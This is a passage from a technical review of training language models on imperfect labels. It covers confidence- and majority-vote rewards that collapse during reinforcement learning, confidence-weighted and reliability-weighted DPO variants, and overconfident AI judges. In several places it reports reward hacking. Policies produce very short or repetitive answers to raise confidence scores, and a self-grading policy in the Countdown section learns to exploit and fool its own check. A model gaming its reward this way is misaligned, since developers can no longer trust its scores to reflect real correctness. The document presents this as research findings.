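The probability of the initial majority answer then converges to 1. The policy can still write different solutions, in their original proportions, but all of them end in that answer. Near the end, the probability left for other answers shrinks at each step by at least a factor of

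$$1 - \eta\left(1 - e^{-1/\beta}\right)$$

The theorem's rate of e^(−1/β) is exact only if every update reaches its optimum (η = 1). Most of the training runs used no penalty, so the theorem predicts the direction of training better than its speed.

He and colleagues checked the prediction on four problems, drawing 1,024 samples at each step. On each problem, the majority answer stayed the same throughout, and its share grew from 7–15 percent to 98.5–99.8 percent within 50 steps. Ordinary runs draw only about eight samples. An answer with a 10 percent share will often not be the most common among eight, so the first assumption is less secure in those runs.

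The theorem alone doesn't imply that accuracy will collapse. If every problem kept its initial majority answer, the trained policy would be about as accurate as the original model's majority vote. Accuracy can fall well below that only if training on some problems also changes the majority answers to others.

### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three competition benchmarks. At first, rewarding the majority answer worked as well as rewarding the true answer, and sometimes better. Later, accuracy fell while the majority reward kept rising.

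He and colleagues tried to prevent this collapse by varying the randomness of sampling, the batch size, the penalty and the number of samples per problem. Drawing more samples sped up the collapse, even though it should make a vote more reliable. Runs with 32 samples collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted through a full pass over the data. Adding a penalty with β = 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. With the most stable settings combined, accuracy still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes.

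Five confidence measures failed in different ways:

| Measure used as reward | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Answers became too short |
| Average log probability | Answers filled up with repeated text |
| Token entropy | Answers filled up with repeated text |
| Self-certainty | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Majority answer | Accuracy declined slowly |

The first three failures follow from the formulas, since brevity and repetition raise those scores without making answers more correct. He and colleagues conclude that settings affect when a collapse happens but don't prevent it. That conclusion is slightly too strong for self-certainty, because training with it stayed stable in several of their tuning runs, though with little improvement. Self-certainty still isn't reliably safe, since accuracy fell to zero for both Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B in Lu and colleagues'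 Intuitor runs.

The results also depended heavily on the starting model. With a Qwen model already trained on worked solutions, more than 80 percent of rewards stayed correct throughout. With the corresponding base model, that share fell to almost zero by step 200, and a Llama base model failed by step 40. Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B, despite being larger.

He et al. suggest using the time to collapse as a predictor of how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. Across seven models, it predicted the gains well and used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. They say the test needs no answer key, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1 percent of rewards agree with the true ones, and measuring that requires an answer key.

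One experiment tested whether training corrects mistakes or only strengthens existing answers. Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on 25 problems, one at a time, with average log probability as the reward. The model's most likely answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its answer, but whether that answer was correct did not change.

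Training on one problem could still help with another. He and colleagues trained on six problems for which the highest-scoring sample was mostly wrong, and two other problems went from wrong to right. This is weak evidence of general improvement, because those two had also changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. They may have been close to changing already.

### Small datasets and test-time training

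Confidence rewards seem safer on small sets of problems. He and colleagues trained on sets of different sizes for 600 steps each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the smaller sizes with three random seeds, every run with 32 problems stayed stable and every run with 512 collapsed. The policy trained on 32 problems also moved only about half as far from the original model as the one trained on 512. He and colleagues think the model memorizes a small set without changing its general behaviour much.

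Confidence rewards suit test-time training, where a developer adapts a model to the same questions it has to answer. Training on the 40 problems of the AMC 2023 competition raised accuracy on those problems and on a different competition, with no collapse. SIF also kept its gains over 80 steps of test-time training, with as few as four samples per prompt.

Training on majority answers can make a model's single samples more accurate than the original model's majority vote. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a majority vote over 1,024 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was right 37.3 percent of the time. After training, single samples from the model were right 48.9 percent of the time. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 50.8 and 68.1 percent. Some majority answers must have changed from wrong to right, which the theorem's first assumption rules out. He and colleagues see this as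 a real gain in ability, but the two differences amount to about three and five of the 30 problems.

In another run, they chose 32 problems for which the majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the labels was right, yet accuracy on two benchmarks still improved. The gains can't have come from learning correct answers to the training problems, so the model may have learned something more general, such as finishing its solutions or presenting results in the expected form. Rising accuracy early in training therefore doesn't prove that the labels are good.

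### Checking from outside

He et al. expect better results from rewards that do not depend on the policy's confidence. A program that runs code or checks a proof scores a given answer the same way however much the policy changes, and checking an answer is often much easier than finding one.

Their own experiment used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an expression, then answered a separate prompt asking whether the expression obeyed the rules and reached the target. Using this verdict as the reward worked much better than using average log probability. The share of correct rewards dipped around step 200 as the model learned to exploit the check, then recovered, while true performance kept improving. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B rose from just above 60 percent accuracy to over 80 percent.

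He et al. class this as an external method, but the model still judged its own work. The base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, and the policy that graded itself in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment eventually learned to fool its own check. Countdown is a favourable case because checking an answer takes only simple arithmetic. A short program could do this exactly, so a developer who can write one has no reason to rely on the model's judgment.

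### Buying true labels for selected problems

When no program can check the answers, a developer can pay for true answers to some of the problems. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first tested whether wrong majority answers cause the collapse. They trained three Qwen3 models on majority answers, then repeated the runs with the wrong answers left out. The filtered runs stayed stable, while the ordinary runs improved and then collapsed. The majority answers in the ordinary runs became steadily less accurate before the collapse.

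The next question is which labels to buy. Wang and colleagues measure how much a true label would change the training signal:

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert_2$$

A is the list of GRPO advantages for the sampled answers under the true label, Ã is the same list under the majority label, and the bars denote the distance between them. If the majority is right, the distance is zero and buying the label would waste money. Suppose five of eight samples agree on a wrong answer. The distance is 2.8 if none of the other three is right, 4.9 if one is, and 5.7 if all three are. Labels are therefore worth most when some samples are right but the majority agree on a wrong answer.

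A developer can't calculate this distance before buying the label, so Wang and colleagues train two small classifiers during the run to estimate it. The classifiers use the spread of answers, the lengths of the responses and the policy's internal activations. One estimates the probability that the majority answer is right. Training keeps the most reliable majority answers and multiplies their advantages by this probability. The other estimates the distance for the remaining problems, and the developer buys labels for those with the highest estimates and discards the rest.

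The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The two middle methods buy labels for 20 percent of the problems.

| Labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Majority answers, plus true labels for random problems | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Selected true labels and reliable majority answers | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
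| True labels for every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Buying labels at random made almost no difference, because the wrong majority answers on the other problems stayed in the training data. Discarding unreliable labels appears to matter as much as choosing which labels to buy. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that chose which problems to label by their true distance, which a developer couldn't know in practice, but kept the majority answers for all the others. It scored 2.1 to 4.1 points below their method across the three models. Buying at random also worked better when training used only the bought labels. On the smallest model, true labels for 40 percent of the problems were enough to match full labelling.

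## How confidence enters the training loss

Developers can rarely afford true labels for every pair, so some of the labels they train on are wrong. They often have an estimate of how likely each label is to be right, based on weighted votes, a reward model's margin or a judge's answer probabilities. The ordinary DPO loss does not use this estimate, so a label with 51 percent confidence counts as much as one with 99 percent.

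Let *p* be the checkers' confidence that a pair's label is right, from 0.5 for a coin toss to 1 for certainty. A developer can use it in four ways:

- Filtering drops pairs with *p* below a threshold and treats the rest as certain.
- Weighting keeps every pair but multiplies its loss by a label weight that grows with *p*.
- A soft label replaces the yes-or-no target with *p* itself.
- A margin requirement makes the policy separate the two answers further when *p* is high.

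### Four gradients

Let *d* be the policy margin, the term β(g_w − g_l) in the DPO loss. It is positive when the policy orders the pair as the label does. The push on a pair is the rate at which its loss falls as *d* grows, so a positive push raises *d* and a negative push lowers it. For ordinary DPO, the loss is −log σ(d) and the push is 1 − σ(d), which shrinks as *d* grows but never reaches zero.

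Filtering leaves this push unchanged for the pairs it keeps. Weighting a pair by *w* changes the push to w(1 − σ(d)), which is also positive at every finite margin. The weight therefore changes how fast the policy margin grows but doesn't make it stop at a finite value.

A soft label averages the losses for the two possible labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

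With a target probability p, the push on d is p − σ(d), which is zero when σ(d) = p and negative when σ(d) is larger. Requiring a margin *m* changes the loss to −log σ(d − m) and the push to 1 − σ(d − m).

Suppose the checkers are 80 percent confident that program B is better than program A, so p = 0.8. A common weight is 2p − 1, or 0.6. With a soft label, the loss is lowest at d = log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The table also uses 1.39 as the required margin.

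| Policy margin *d* | Kept after filtering | Weight of 0.6 | Soft label of 0.8 | Margin requirement of 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.15 | 0.17 |

When training starts, *d* is zero, and the weight and the soft label both give a push of p − 0.5. They differ everywhere else. Rearranging the soft-label loss shows why:

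$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = (2p-1)\big[-\log\sigma(d)\big] + (1-p)\big[-\log\sigma(d)-\log\sigma(-d)\big]$$

The first part is the weighted yes-or-no label. The second part is smallest at d = 0, so it pulls the two answers towards equality. This makes the soft label's push weaker than the weight's when d is above zero and stronger when d is below zero. If the policy already has the right order and the label is wrong, the soft label therefore pushes the policy harder towards the wrong order than the weight does.

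The margin requirement gives the strongest push in every row. At p = 0.5 the requirement is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO, so even a label no more reliable than a coin toss gets the full push. A developer who wants uncertain labels to count for less needs a filter, a weight or a soft label instead.

These gradients describe a single pair, but the policy also learns from similar pairs. Suppose 20 percent of a large group of similar pairs have reversed labels, with no pattern the policy could learn. If *d* now measures the policy margin in favour of the better answer, the average push from ordinary DPO is 0.8(1 − σ(d)) − 0.2σ(d), or 0.8 − σ(d). This push also reaches zero when σ(d) is 80 percent, because the mislabelled pairs push in the opposite direction. The push from a weighted label never reaches zero, which matters most when the policy can memorize individual pairs, for example during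 several passes over a small dataset.

It also depends on the loss. A variant of DPO called identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a squared error:

$$\left(g_w - g_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With this loss, even a label with full confidence has a finite target, which is 5 when β = 0.1. Weighting the example leaves that target unchanged, while a soft label of *p* moves it to (2p − 1)/(2β), or 3 for 80 percent confidence. Using a soft label with this loss is therefore equivalent to using a margin that depends on confidence.

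A developer with a reward model can also take the margin from its scores. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) describes training a policy by distilling a reward model. The method performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data.

### Whether training should stop at *p*

Training the policy to a preference probability of *p* makes sense if *p* measures how divided people are. If 80 percent of people prefer B, the correct margin under the Bradley-Terry formula is 1.39, and the soft label trains the policy toward that margin. But if B is definitely better and *p* is below 1 only because the checkers might be wrong, a policy that stops at 80 percent has learned the checkers' error rate as well as the right answer.

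Matching *p* may be the wrong goal even when people are divided. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) tests this on a toy problem with 100 possible actions, whose rewards follow a straight line. The training examples cluster around two actions, one of which has a low reward. The policy trained with soft labels reproduced the data accurately, but its most likely action was in the low-reward cluster. Ordinary DPO moved probability towards high-reward actions. If a language model always writes its most likely answer, training has to make the best answer the most likely one, and accurate probabilities for the other answers don't improve the output.

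The paper's alternative multiplies the policy margin by 2p − 1 inside the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,d\big)$$

Multiplying d by 2p − 1 inside the sigmoid gives a gradient of size (2p − 1)(1 − σ((2p − 1)d)). For p = 0.8, this is 0.30 at d = 0, the same as with an ordinary weight, but it shrinks more slowly as d grows. At d = 3 it is 0.085, compared with 0.028 for the ordinary weight. A label with p = 0.5 has no effect, whereas an ordinary soft label of 0.5 moves d back towards zero whenever the policy favours one answer.

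In the paper's language-model experiments, a large model, PaLM 2-L, supplied the soft labels for summaries, conversations and plans. The new loss improved on ordinary soft labels most clearly when the labels were mostly of modest confidence. (The paper calls its method GDPO, but it has nothing to do with the reward-scaling method of the same name.)

Bai and colleagues' good results with soft labels don't contradict this, because those labels trained a reward model, whose job is to predict preferences.

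### Weights from a small annotator

A direct comparison of weighting and filtering comes from Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. Their method, Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization, uses a small language model as the annotator:

1. Turn the small model into a reward model by fitting it to human labels for 30 percent of the pairs.
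2. Use the annotator to label the other 70 percent.
3. Train a larger model on those labels, multiplying each pair's loss by the annotator's confidence.

The weight is

$$C = 2\big(\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 0.5\big)$$

where s_w and s_l are the annotator's scores for the preferred and rejected answers. The logistic function gives the annotator's probability *p* that its label is right, so the weight is 2p − 1.

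The annotators were OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the larger models had 1.3 to 14 billion parameters. The data came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, Reddit summaries and UltraFeedback. A separate reward model scored each trained model's answers against those of the same model before preference training, so a result of 50 percent would mean no improvement.

The table shows averages for helpfulness conversations, harmlessness conversations and the two combined:

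| Labels used for DPO | OPT-1.3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| Annotator's labels, all pairs | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Annotator's labels, most confident 50% | 67.8% | 64.0% |
| Annotator's labels, most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| Annotator's labels, all pairs, weighted | 71.8% | 72.7% |

Across both models, weighting averaged 72.3 percent and filtering to the most confident 30 percent averaged 68.5. Much of this 3.8-point lead comes from Qwen on helpfulness, where weighting scored 70.8 percent and filtering 58.7. Without that case, the lead falls to 2.1 points. Every run lasted five epochs, so the filtered runs also had less than a third as many updates as the weighted runs.

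Afzali and colleagues tried four weight functions on Qwen2.5-7B. Here *s* is the difference between the annotator's two scores:

| Weight | At 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ(s) − 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 72.7% |
| σ(s) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 69.4% |
| Smaller of *s* and 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 68.4% |
| Smaller of 0.2*s* and 1 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 70.1% |

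The first function did best on all three datasets. The second gives a label with 50 percent confidence half the weight of one with 100 percent confidence, although a 50 percent label contains no information. The third gives full weight to every label above 73 percent confidence, so it treats fairly confident and very confident labels the same.

Each of these results comes from a single training run, and some baseline scores differ between comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B trained on human labels for the combined conversations scored 61.8 percent in one comparison and 71.1 percent in another, with apparently the same set-up. The weighted run scored 75.2 percent, so it leads human labels by about 13 points or about 4, depending on which baseline is used. Whatever caused the baselines to differ may also explain part of the gap between the weighted and unweighted rows.

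Using a reward model as the scorer is another weakness, because it may share the annotator's preferences. Judging with GPT-4 gave results in the same direction. Averaged over six combinations of model and loss, GPT-4 chose the trained model's answer 70.6 percent of the time when training used weighting and 66.3 percent when it used human labels.

The annotators matched human labels only 63 to 69 percent of the time. Their labels could still be useful, because some disagreements involve two answers of nearly equal quality, and those pairs get little weight. But the runs with human labels used no weights, so they don't show whether the small annotators' labels were better. A run with human labels and the same weighting would help separate the effect of the labels from that of the weighting.

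Afzali and colleagues call their confidence score "well-calibrated", but their only support is that it lies between 0 and 1. They never compare it with how often the annotator is right. Filtering succeeded, which is indirect evidence that confident labels are more useful, but it may also mean that pairs with an obvious difference are easier to learn from. In one of their examples, the annotator gave a weight of 0.9999 to a label that contradicted the human one.

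The method also relied on a fixed set of pairs. When Qwen2.5-3B instead wrote new answers during training and the annotator labelled them, the score was 55.1 percent, compared with 85.3 percent for labels from a dedicated reward model. The annotator had learned from older answers that differed from the new ones.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested a similar weight on images. They trained a model to score Chinese paintings, using scores derived from its own pairwise judgments as labels. The reward was higher when the model's new scores put two paintings in the same order as the labels. Each pair had the weight

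$$w = \min\left(\frac{|\text{difference in label scores}|}{\tau},\, 1\right)$$

where τ is a threshold. Near-ties therefore counted for little, and all pairs with a gap above the threshold counted equally.

With the weight, the average rank correlation with expert scores rose from 0.660 to 0.709. It rose for all three types of painting, and most for landscapes, from 0.613 to 0.686. This comparison isolates the weight's effect better than Afzali and colleagues' main results, because both runs used the same labels and settings. But the test had only 150 paintings, and changing the random seed that selected the reference paintings moved the average by 0.013, about a quarter of the gain. The training also used GRPO, so the result may not hold for DPO.

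### One error rate for every pair

A developer may know roughly how many labels are wrong without knowing which. If the overall error rate is ε, conservative DPO gives every pair a soft label of 1 − ε. Robust DPO instead subtracts the expected effect of the errors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[-\log\sigma(d)\big] - \varepsilon\big[-\log\sigma(-d)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

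These two corrections shift the push in opposite directions. The table assumes an error rate of 20 percent. The last column also assumes that the policy can't distinguish wrong labels from correct ones, and *d* is the policy margin in favour of the better answer.

| Loss | Push on one pair | Average push towards the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | 0.8 − σ(d) | 0.68 − σ(d) |
| Ordinary DPO | 1 − σ(d) | 0.8 − σ(d) |
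| Robust DPO | 1.33 − σ(d) | 1 − σ(d) |

Conservative DPO allows for the errors twice. The wrong labels already lower the average to 80 percent, and the soft label then lowers it to 68. Robust DPO gives the same average push as ordinary DPO with perfect labels, but it does so by pushing harder on every pair, including the mislabelled ones. The correction grows quickly with the error rate. At 40 percent errors, the 1.33 becomes 3, so a few unusual pairs can have a large effect.

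### Estimating reliability during training

A single error rate can't identify which labels are wrong. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate a separate weight for each pair while the policy trains. Their model of the label is

$$P(\text{reported label}) = w\,\sigma(d) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-d)$$

The weight *w* is the probability that the reported label matches the true preference. It enters the probability used to compute the loss, whereas an ordinary label weight multiplies the loss itself. At w = 1 the loss is ordinary DPO. At w = 0.5 the label has a probability of one half under any policy, so the pair has no effect on training. Below 0.5 training favors the rejected answer, and at w = 0 it treats that answer as the preferred one.

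Placing the weight there greatly reduces the push when the policy strongly contradicts a label. With 80 percent confidence and a policy margin of −4, the push is 0.98 under ordinary DPO, 0.78 with a soft label and 0.59 with a weight of 0.6 on the loss. Under this formula, with w = 0.8, it is only 0.05, because an error now explains the label much better than a true preference does.

The weights can't all be free, because the policy could then explain any label by changing its weight. Luo and colleagues therefore add a penalty for moving a weight away from 1. The penalty levels off for very low weights, so reversing a label has a fixed cost. Each weight ends up in one of three states:

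- It stays at exactly 1 if the policy agrees with the label or contradicts it only mildly.
- It falls to a value between 0 and 1 if the contradiction is stronger.
- It reaches exactly 0, which reverses the label, if the contradiction is very strong and the settings allow it.

The training procedure for language models has four steps:

1. Train with ordinary DPO for the first 7 percent of updates.
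2. Divide each pair's policy margin by a measure of the typical spread in the 2,000 most recent pairs.
3. Lower the weight if the result is below a cut-off, which was −0.85 in the experiments.
4. Update the policy with the new weights, and recalculate each weight when its pair comes up again.

The second step is necessary because policy margins grow during training, so a fixed cut-off on the raw margins would flag more and more pairs. With the settings in the language-model runs, a pair at −2 settles at a weight of about 0.64. No weight can fall below 0.54, so the method can almost ignore a label but never reverse it.

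### How much one label can show

Even a perfect policy couldn't identify every wrong label. Suppose the true margin *d* for a pair is known, and the reported label is equally likely to be genuine or reversed. Luo and colleagues prove that any test for telling these cases apart has an error rate of at least

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

This is 27 percent for a margin of 1, 12 percent for 2 and 1.8 percent for 4. The limit exists because people sometimes do prefer the answer that usually loses. If 73 percent of people prefer B to A, a label in favour of A may be a mistake or come from one of the other 27 percent.

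In a large dataset, even a low error rate leaves some mistakes. Finding every reversed label among *n* pairs requires margins of about log *n*, which is 9.9 for 20,000 pairs. This limit applies when each pair has a single yes-or-no label. A developer with several checkers has more information, if the checkers don't all make the same mistakes.

The method also needs a starting policy that is mostly right. As with Dawid and Skene's error tables, the formula fits equally well if every label is reversed and every weight *w* becomes 1 − w. Starting with ordinary DPO and penalising reversals favours the solution that treats most labels as correct.

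Wrong labels can mislead the starting policy even when they are a minority. Random reversals of fewer than half the pairs should weaken what DPO learns without changing its direction, at least when the features of the data are symmetric. But if the checkers overrate long answers and DPO learns to prefer length, the correct labels that favour short answers will look like errors. Luo and colleagues show that a minority of errors tied to a feature can pull DPO towards a wrong preference, and that their method then stays near that preference. Training can reinforce a mistake the policy has already made, as it can with rewards based on the policy's own confidence.

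### Results with reversed labels

In simulations with a simple linear model, the method was good at finding obvious errors. When labels were reversed only on pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5, it flagged 95 percent of the reversed labels and 0.8 percent of the correct ones. When errors depended on an irrelevant feature and affected 40 percent of pairs, none of the tested methods recovered the right direction.

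Luo and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, after reversing up to 30 percent of the labels at random. They used a Skywork reward model to compare each policy's answers to 2,000 prompts with the answers from a policy trained by DPO on the original labels. The table shows each policy's win rate in this comparison, averaged over three runs, and 50 percent means equal to DPO without added errors. They gave conservative and robust DPO the true rate of added errors.

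| Method | No labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability-Weighted DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The first three methods rank in the order their average pushes predict, with conservative DPO last. Reliability-Weighted DPO did no worse as errors increased. Its apparent rise to 55.1 percent is within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 2.9 points at that error rate.

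Reliability-Weighted DPO's success doesn't seem to come from finding the reversed labels. It flagged only about 30 percent of them, along with 11 to 13 percent of the other labels. When 10 percent of all labels were reversed, just 24 percent of the labels it flagged were reversed ones. That share rose to half when 30 percent of all labels were reversed.

PLC-DPO gives a stronger reason for doubt. It estimates whether each label is right, reversed or a tie, then mixes the corresponding losses. Luo and colleagues recalculated its corrections from the final policy and found that they fell on reversed labels no more often than chance, yet its win rates were just as high. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were reversed. Errors in UltraFeedback's original labels may account for part of that gain. Both methods may also help by training less on pairs that are hard for the policy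 to fit, whether or not their labels are wrong.

The policies also became worse at predicting the original labels. With 30 percent of labels reversed, Reliability-Weighted DPO ordered 61.2 percent of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 65.3 percent for ordinary DPO and 66.9 percent for conservative DPO, which had the lowest win rate. This fits the argument that predicting preferences accurately and producing good answers are different goals. It could also mean that the Skywork model's scores reflect something other than what the UltraFeedback labels measure. A second judge would help distinguish between these explanations.

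Luo and colleagues prove that their method finds the right direction and the detectable errors in a linear model, even when a fixed share of labels is wrong. The proof doesn't cover the language-model runs, which updated the policy in small batches and used settings that could not reverse a label. Those runs also tested only randomly reversed labels, which are easier to handle than the errors of checkers that share a bias toward length or style.

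## Risks of weighting labels by confidence

Weighting labels by confidence helps if high-confidence labels are right more often than low-confidence ones, but it does harm where the checkers give wrong labels high confidence. The invented dataset below has 1,000 preference pairs, each weighted by 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the checkers' reported confidence.

| Pairs | Number | Reported confidence | Labels that are right | Weight per pair | Wrong labels | Total weight of wrong labels |
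|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 500 | 0.95 | 95% | 0.9 | 25 | 22.5 |
| Biased | 100 | 0.95 | 40% | 0.9 | 60 | 54 |
| Uncertain | 400 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.2 | 160 | 32 |

In the biased pairs, the worse answer usually has a style that the checkers overrate, such as an assured tone. Without weights, 24.5 percent of the labels are wrong. Weighting reduces the wrong labels' share to 17.5 percent (108.5 of a total weight of 620), but it raises the biased pairs' share of the wrong labels' weight from 24 to 50 percent.

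Errors tied to one feature can do more damage than scattered ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives an example from human raters. A shift in preference from 50 to 53 percent is small for one pair, but if it always favours the same wording, a reward model may learn to reward that wording.

Suppose the uncertain pairs would teach the policy to ignore the style. Right labels outnumber wrong ones by 80 among those pairs, while wrong labels outnumber right ones by 20 among the biased pairs. Weighting by confidence reduces the first margin to 16 and the second to 18, so the biased pairs now outweigh the uncertain ones.

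### How the weights do harm

Weights can even create a preference from evenly split labels. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive the policy margin at which weighted DPO settles. If a share *q* of the labels favours one answer, with weight g₊, and the rest favour the other, with weight g₋, the margin is

$$d^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{g_+}{g_-}$$

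Giving every label the same weight produces the same result as ordinary DPO. Unequal weights can change the result. If half the labels favour the stylish answer with 0.95 confidence and half favour the plain one with 0.6, ordinary DPO would learn no preference. Weighting these labels by 0.9 and 0.2 respectively gives a margin of log 4.5, or about 1.5, so the policy prefers the stylish answer with a probability of 82 percent.

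Low weights also reduce the influence of hard pairs on training. The uncertain pairs are 40 percent of the invented dataset but have only 13 percent of its weight, although 240 of their labels are right. Some of these pairs may compare two good answers that differ in one important detail. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) argues for favouring hard pairs, defined as those with a small policy margin, because they produce larger gradients than pairs the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin. But gradients are even larger when the policy contradicts the label, so a large gradient can also be a sign of a wrong label.

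Xiao and colleagues got poor results from pairs with close reward-model scores, but this doesn't settle whether weighting labels by confidence is harmful, because a pair can be hard for the policy and easy for a checker. Confidence weighting keeps such pairs and suppresses those that are hard for the checkers. When the checkers and the policy are similar language models, the pairs that are hard for the checkers may often be hard for the policy too.

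Another risk comes from using one score for both the label and its weight. The sign of the margin sets the label and its size sets the weight, which is legitimate if the resulting probability is calibrated. But if the score is wrong, the same error affects both. Suppose B is better than A by 0.5 points and a reward model overrates A. An error of 1 point reverses the label and gives it a weight of 0.24, while an error of 3 points gives the reversed label a weight of 0.85.

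Choosing pairs by score adds to the problem, because the same random errors then affect which pair is chosen, how it is labeled and how much weight it gets. If four equally good answers have scores that differ only through random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest and lowest scores will be about 2.06 apart on average. A margin of that size gives a weight of 0.77 to a label that is no better than random.

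Using a second checker to set the weight can add new information. If two independent checkers are each right 80 percent of the time and the first sets the label, the label is right 94 percent of the time when they agree and 50 percent when they disagree. The weights should therefore be 0.88 when they agree and 0 when they disagree. Much of this benefit disappears if the checkers make the same errors.

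Differences in margin scale between reward models are a problem even when every label is right. Suppose one reward model labels coding pairs and another labels conversation pairs, and the coding model's margins are four times as large for equally reliable verdicts. A conversation pair with a margin of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.24, while the equivalent coding pair has a margin of 2 and gets a weight of 0.76. Each coding pair then has about three times the influence of a conversation pair.

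A judge's stated confidence has no dependable scale. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier findings that these figures are often too high or cluster on round numbers. If a judge answers "90 percent" almost every time, weighting labels by its confidence gives nearly all of them the same weight.

Finally, uneven weights reduce the amount of data that training effectively uses. The effective sample size is

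$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For the invented dataset, the effective sample size is 620²/502, or about 766. If the pairs' errors are independent and equally variable, a weighted average over all 1,000 pairs is as noisy as a plain average over 766. More uneven weights reduce the effective sample size further, to about 182 if 50 pairs have a weight of 1 and 950 have a weight of 0.05. The formula measures only how uneven the weights are, so a dataset can have a large effective sample size and still contain many biased labels.

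### Judges that are confident and wrong

Much of the recent evidence on judges' confidence concerns decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, with sixteen other judges, using the probability of the chosen answer as the judge's confidence. On the preference pairs of RewardBench, Jev and GPT-6 Astra were each right 92.5 percent of the time. On the harder JudgeBench, Jev scored 78.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 93.1 percent, but GPT-6 Astra cost 277 times as much to run.

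The table shows how many of each judge's errors had a confidence of at least 0.9:

| Judge | Confident errors as a share of all its errors, RewardBench | The same, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% |

On these benchmarks, confidence weights would reduce the influence of most of Jev's errors but leave most of Gemini's with nearly full weight. However, the share of a judge's errors made with high confidence doesn't show how often its confident verdicts are wrong. On JudgeBench, 6.5 percent of Jev's confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 2.0 percent of GPT-6's, because GPT-6 made far fewer errors there in total.

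Some judges are also confident in verdicts that depend on the order of the answers. When Li and colleagues swapped the two answers, only 3 of Jev's 95 reversed verdicts had a confidence of 0.9 or more. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the share was 52 percent, and for Qwen3.5-27B it was 70 percent. Averaging the probabilities over both orders is a cheap correction for such judges. It raised Gemini's error-detection score from 0.82 to 0.91 and Qwen's from 0.69 to 0.83, while Jev's hardly changed. (This score is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence is useless.)

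Jev's confidence was a less reliable guide to its errors when style was misleading. On RM-Bench, which presents the same content in different writing styles, error detection was 0.84 when both answers had the same style and 0.76 when the worse answer was more elaborate. Among verdicts with confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, 5 percent were wrong on the same-style pairs and 17 percent on the misleading pairs. A weight of 2p − 1 would be almost the same for both sets. Very high confidence was still informative, since only 5 of the 354 verdicts above 0.99 on the misleading pairs were wrong.

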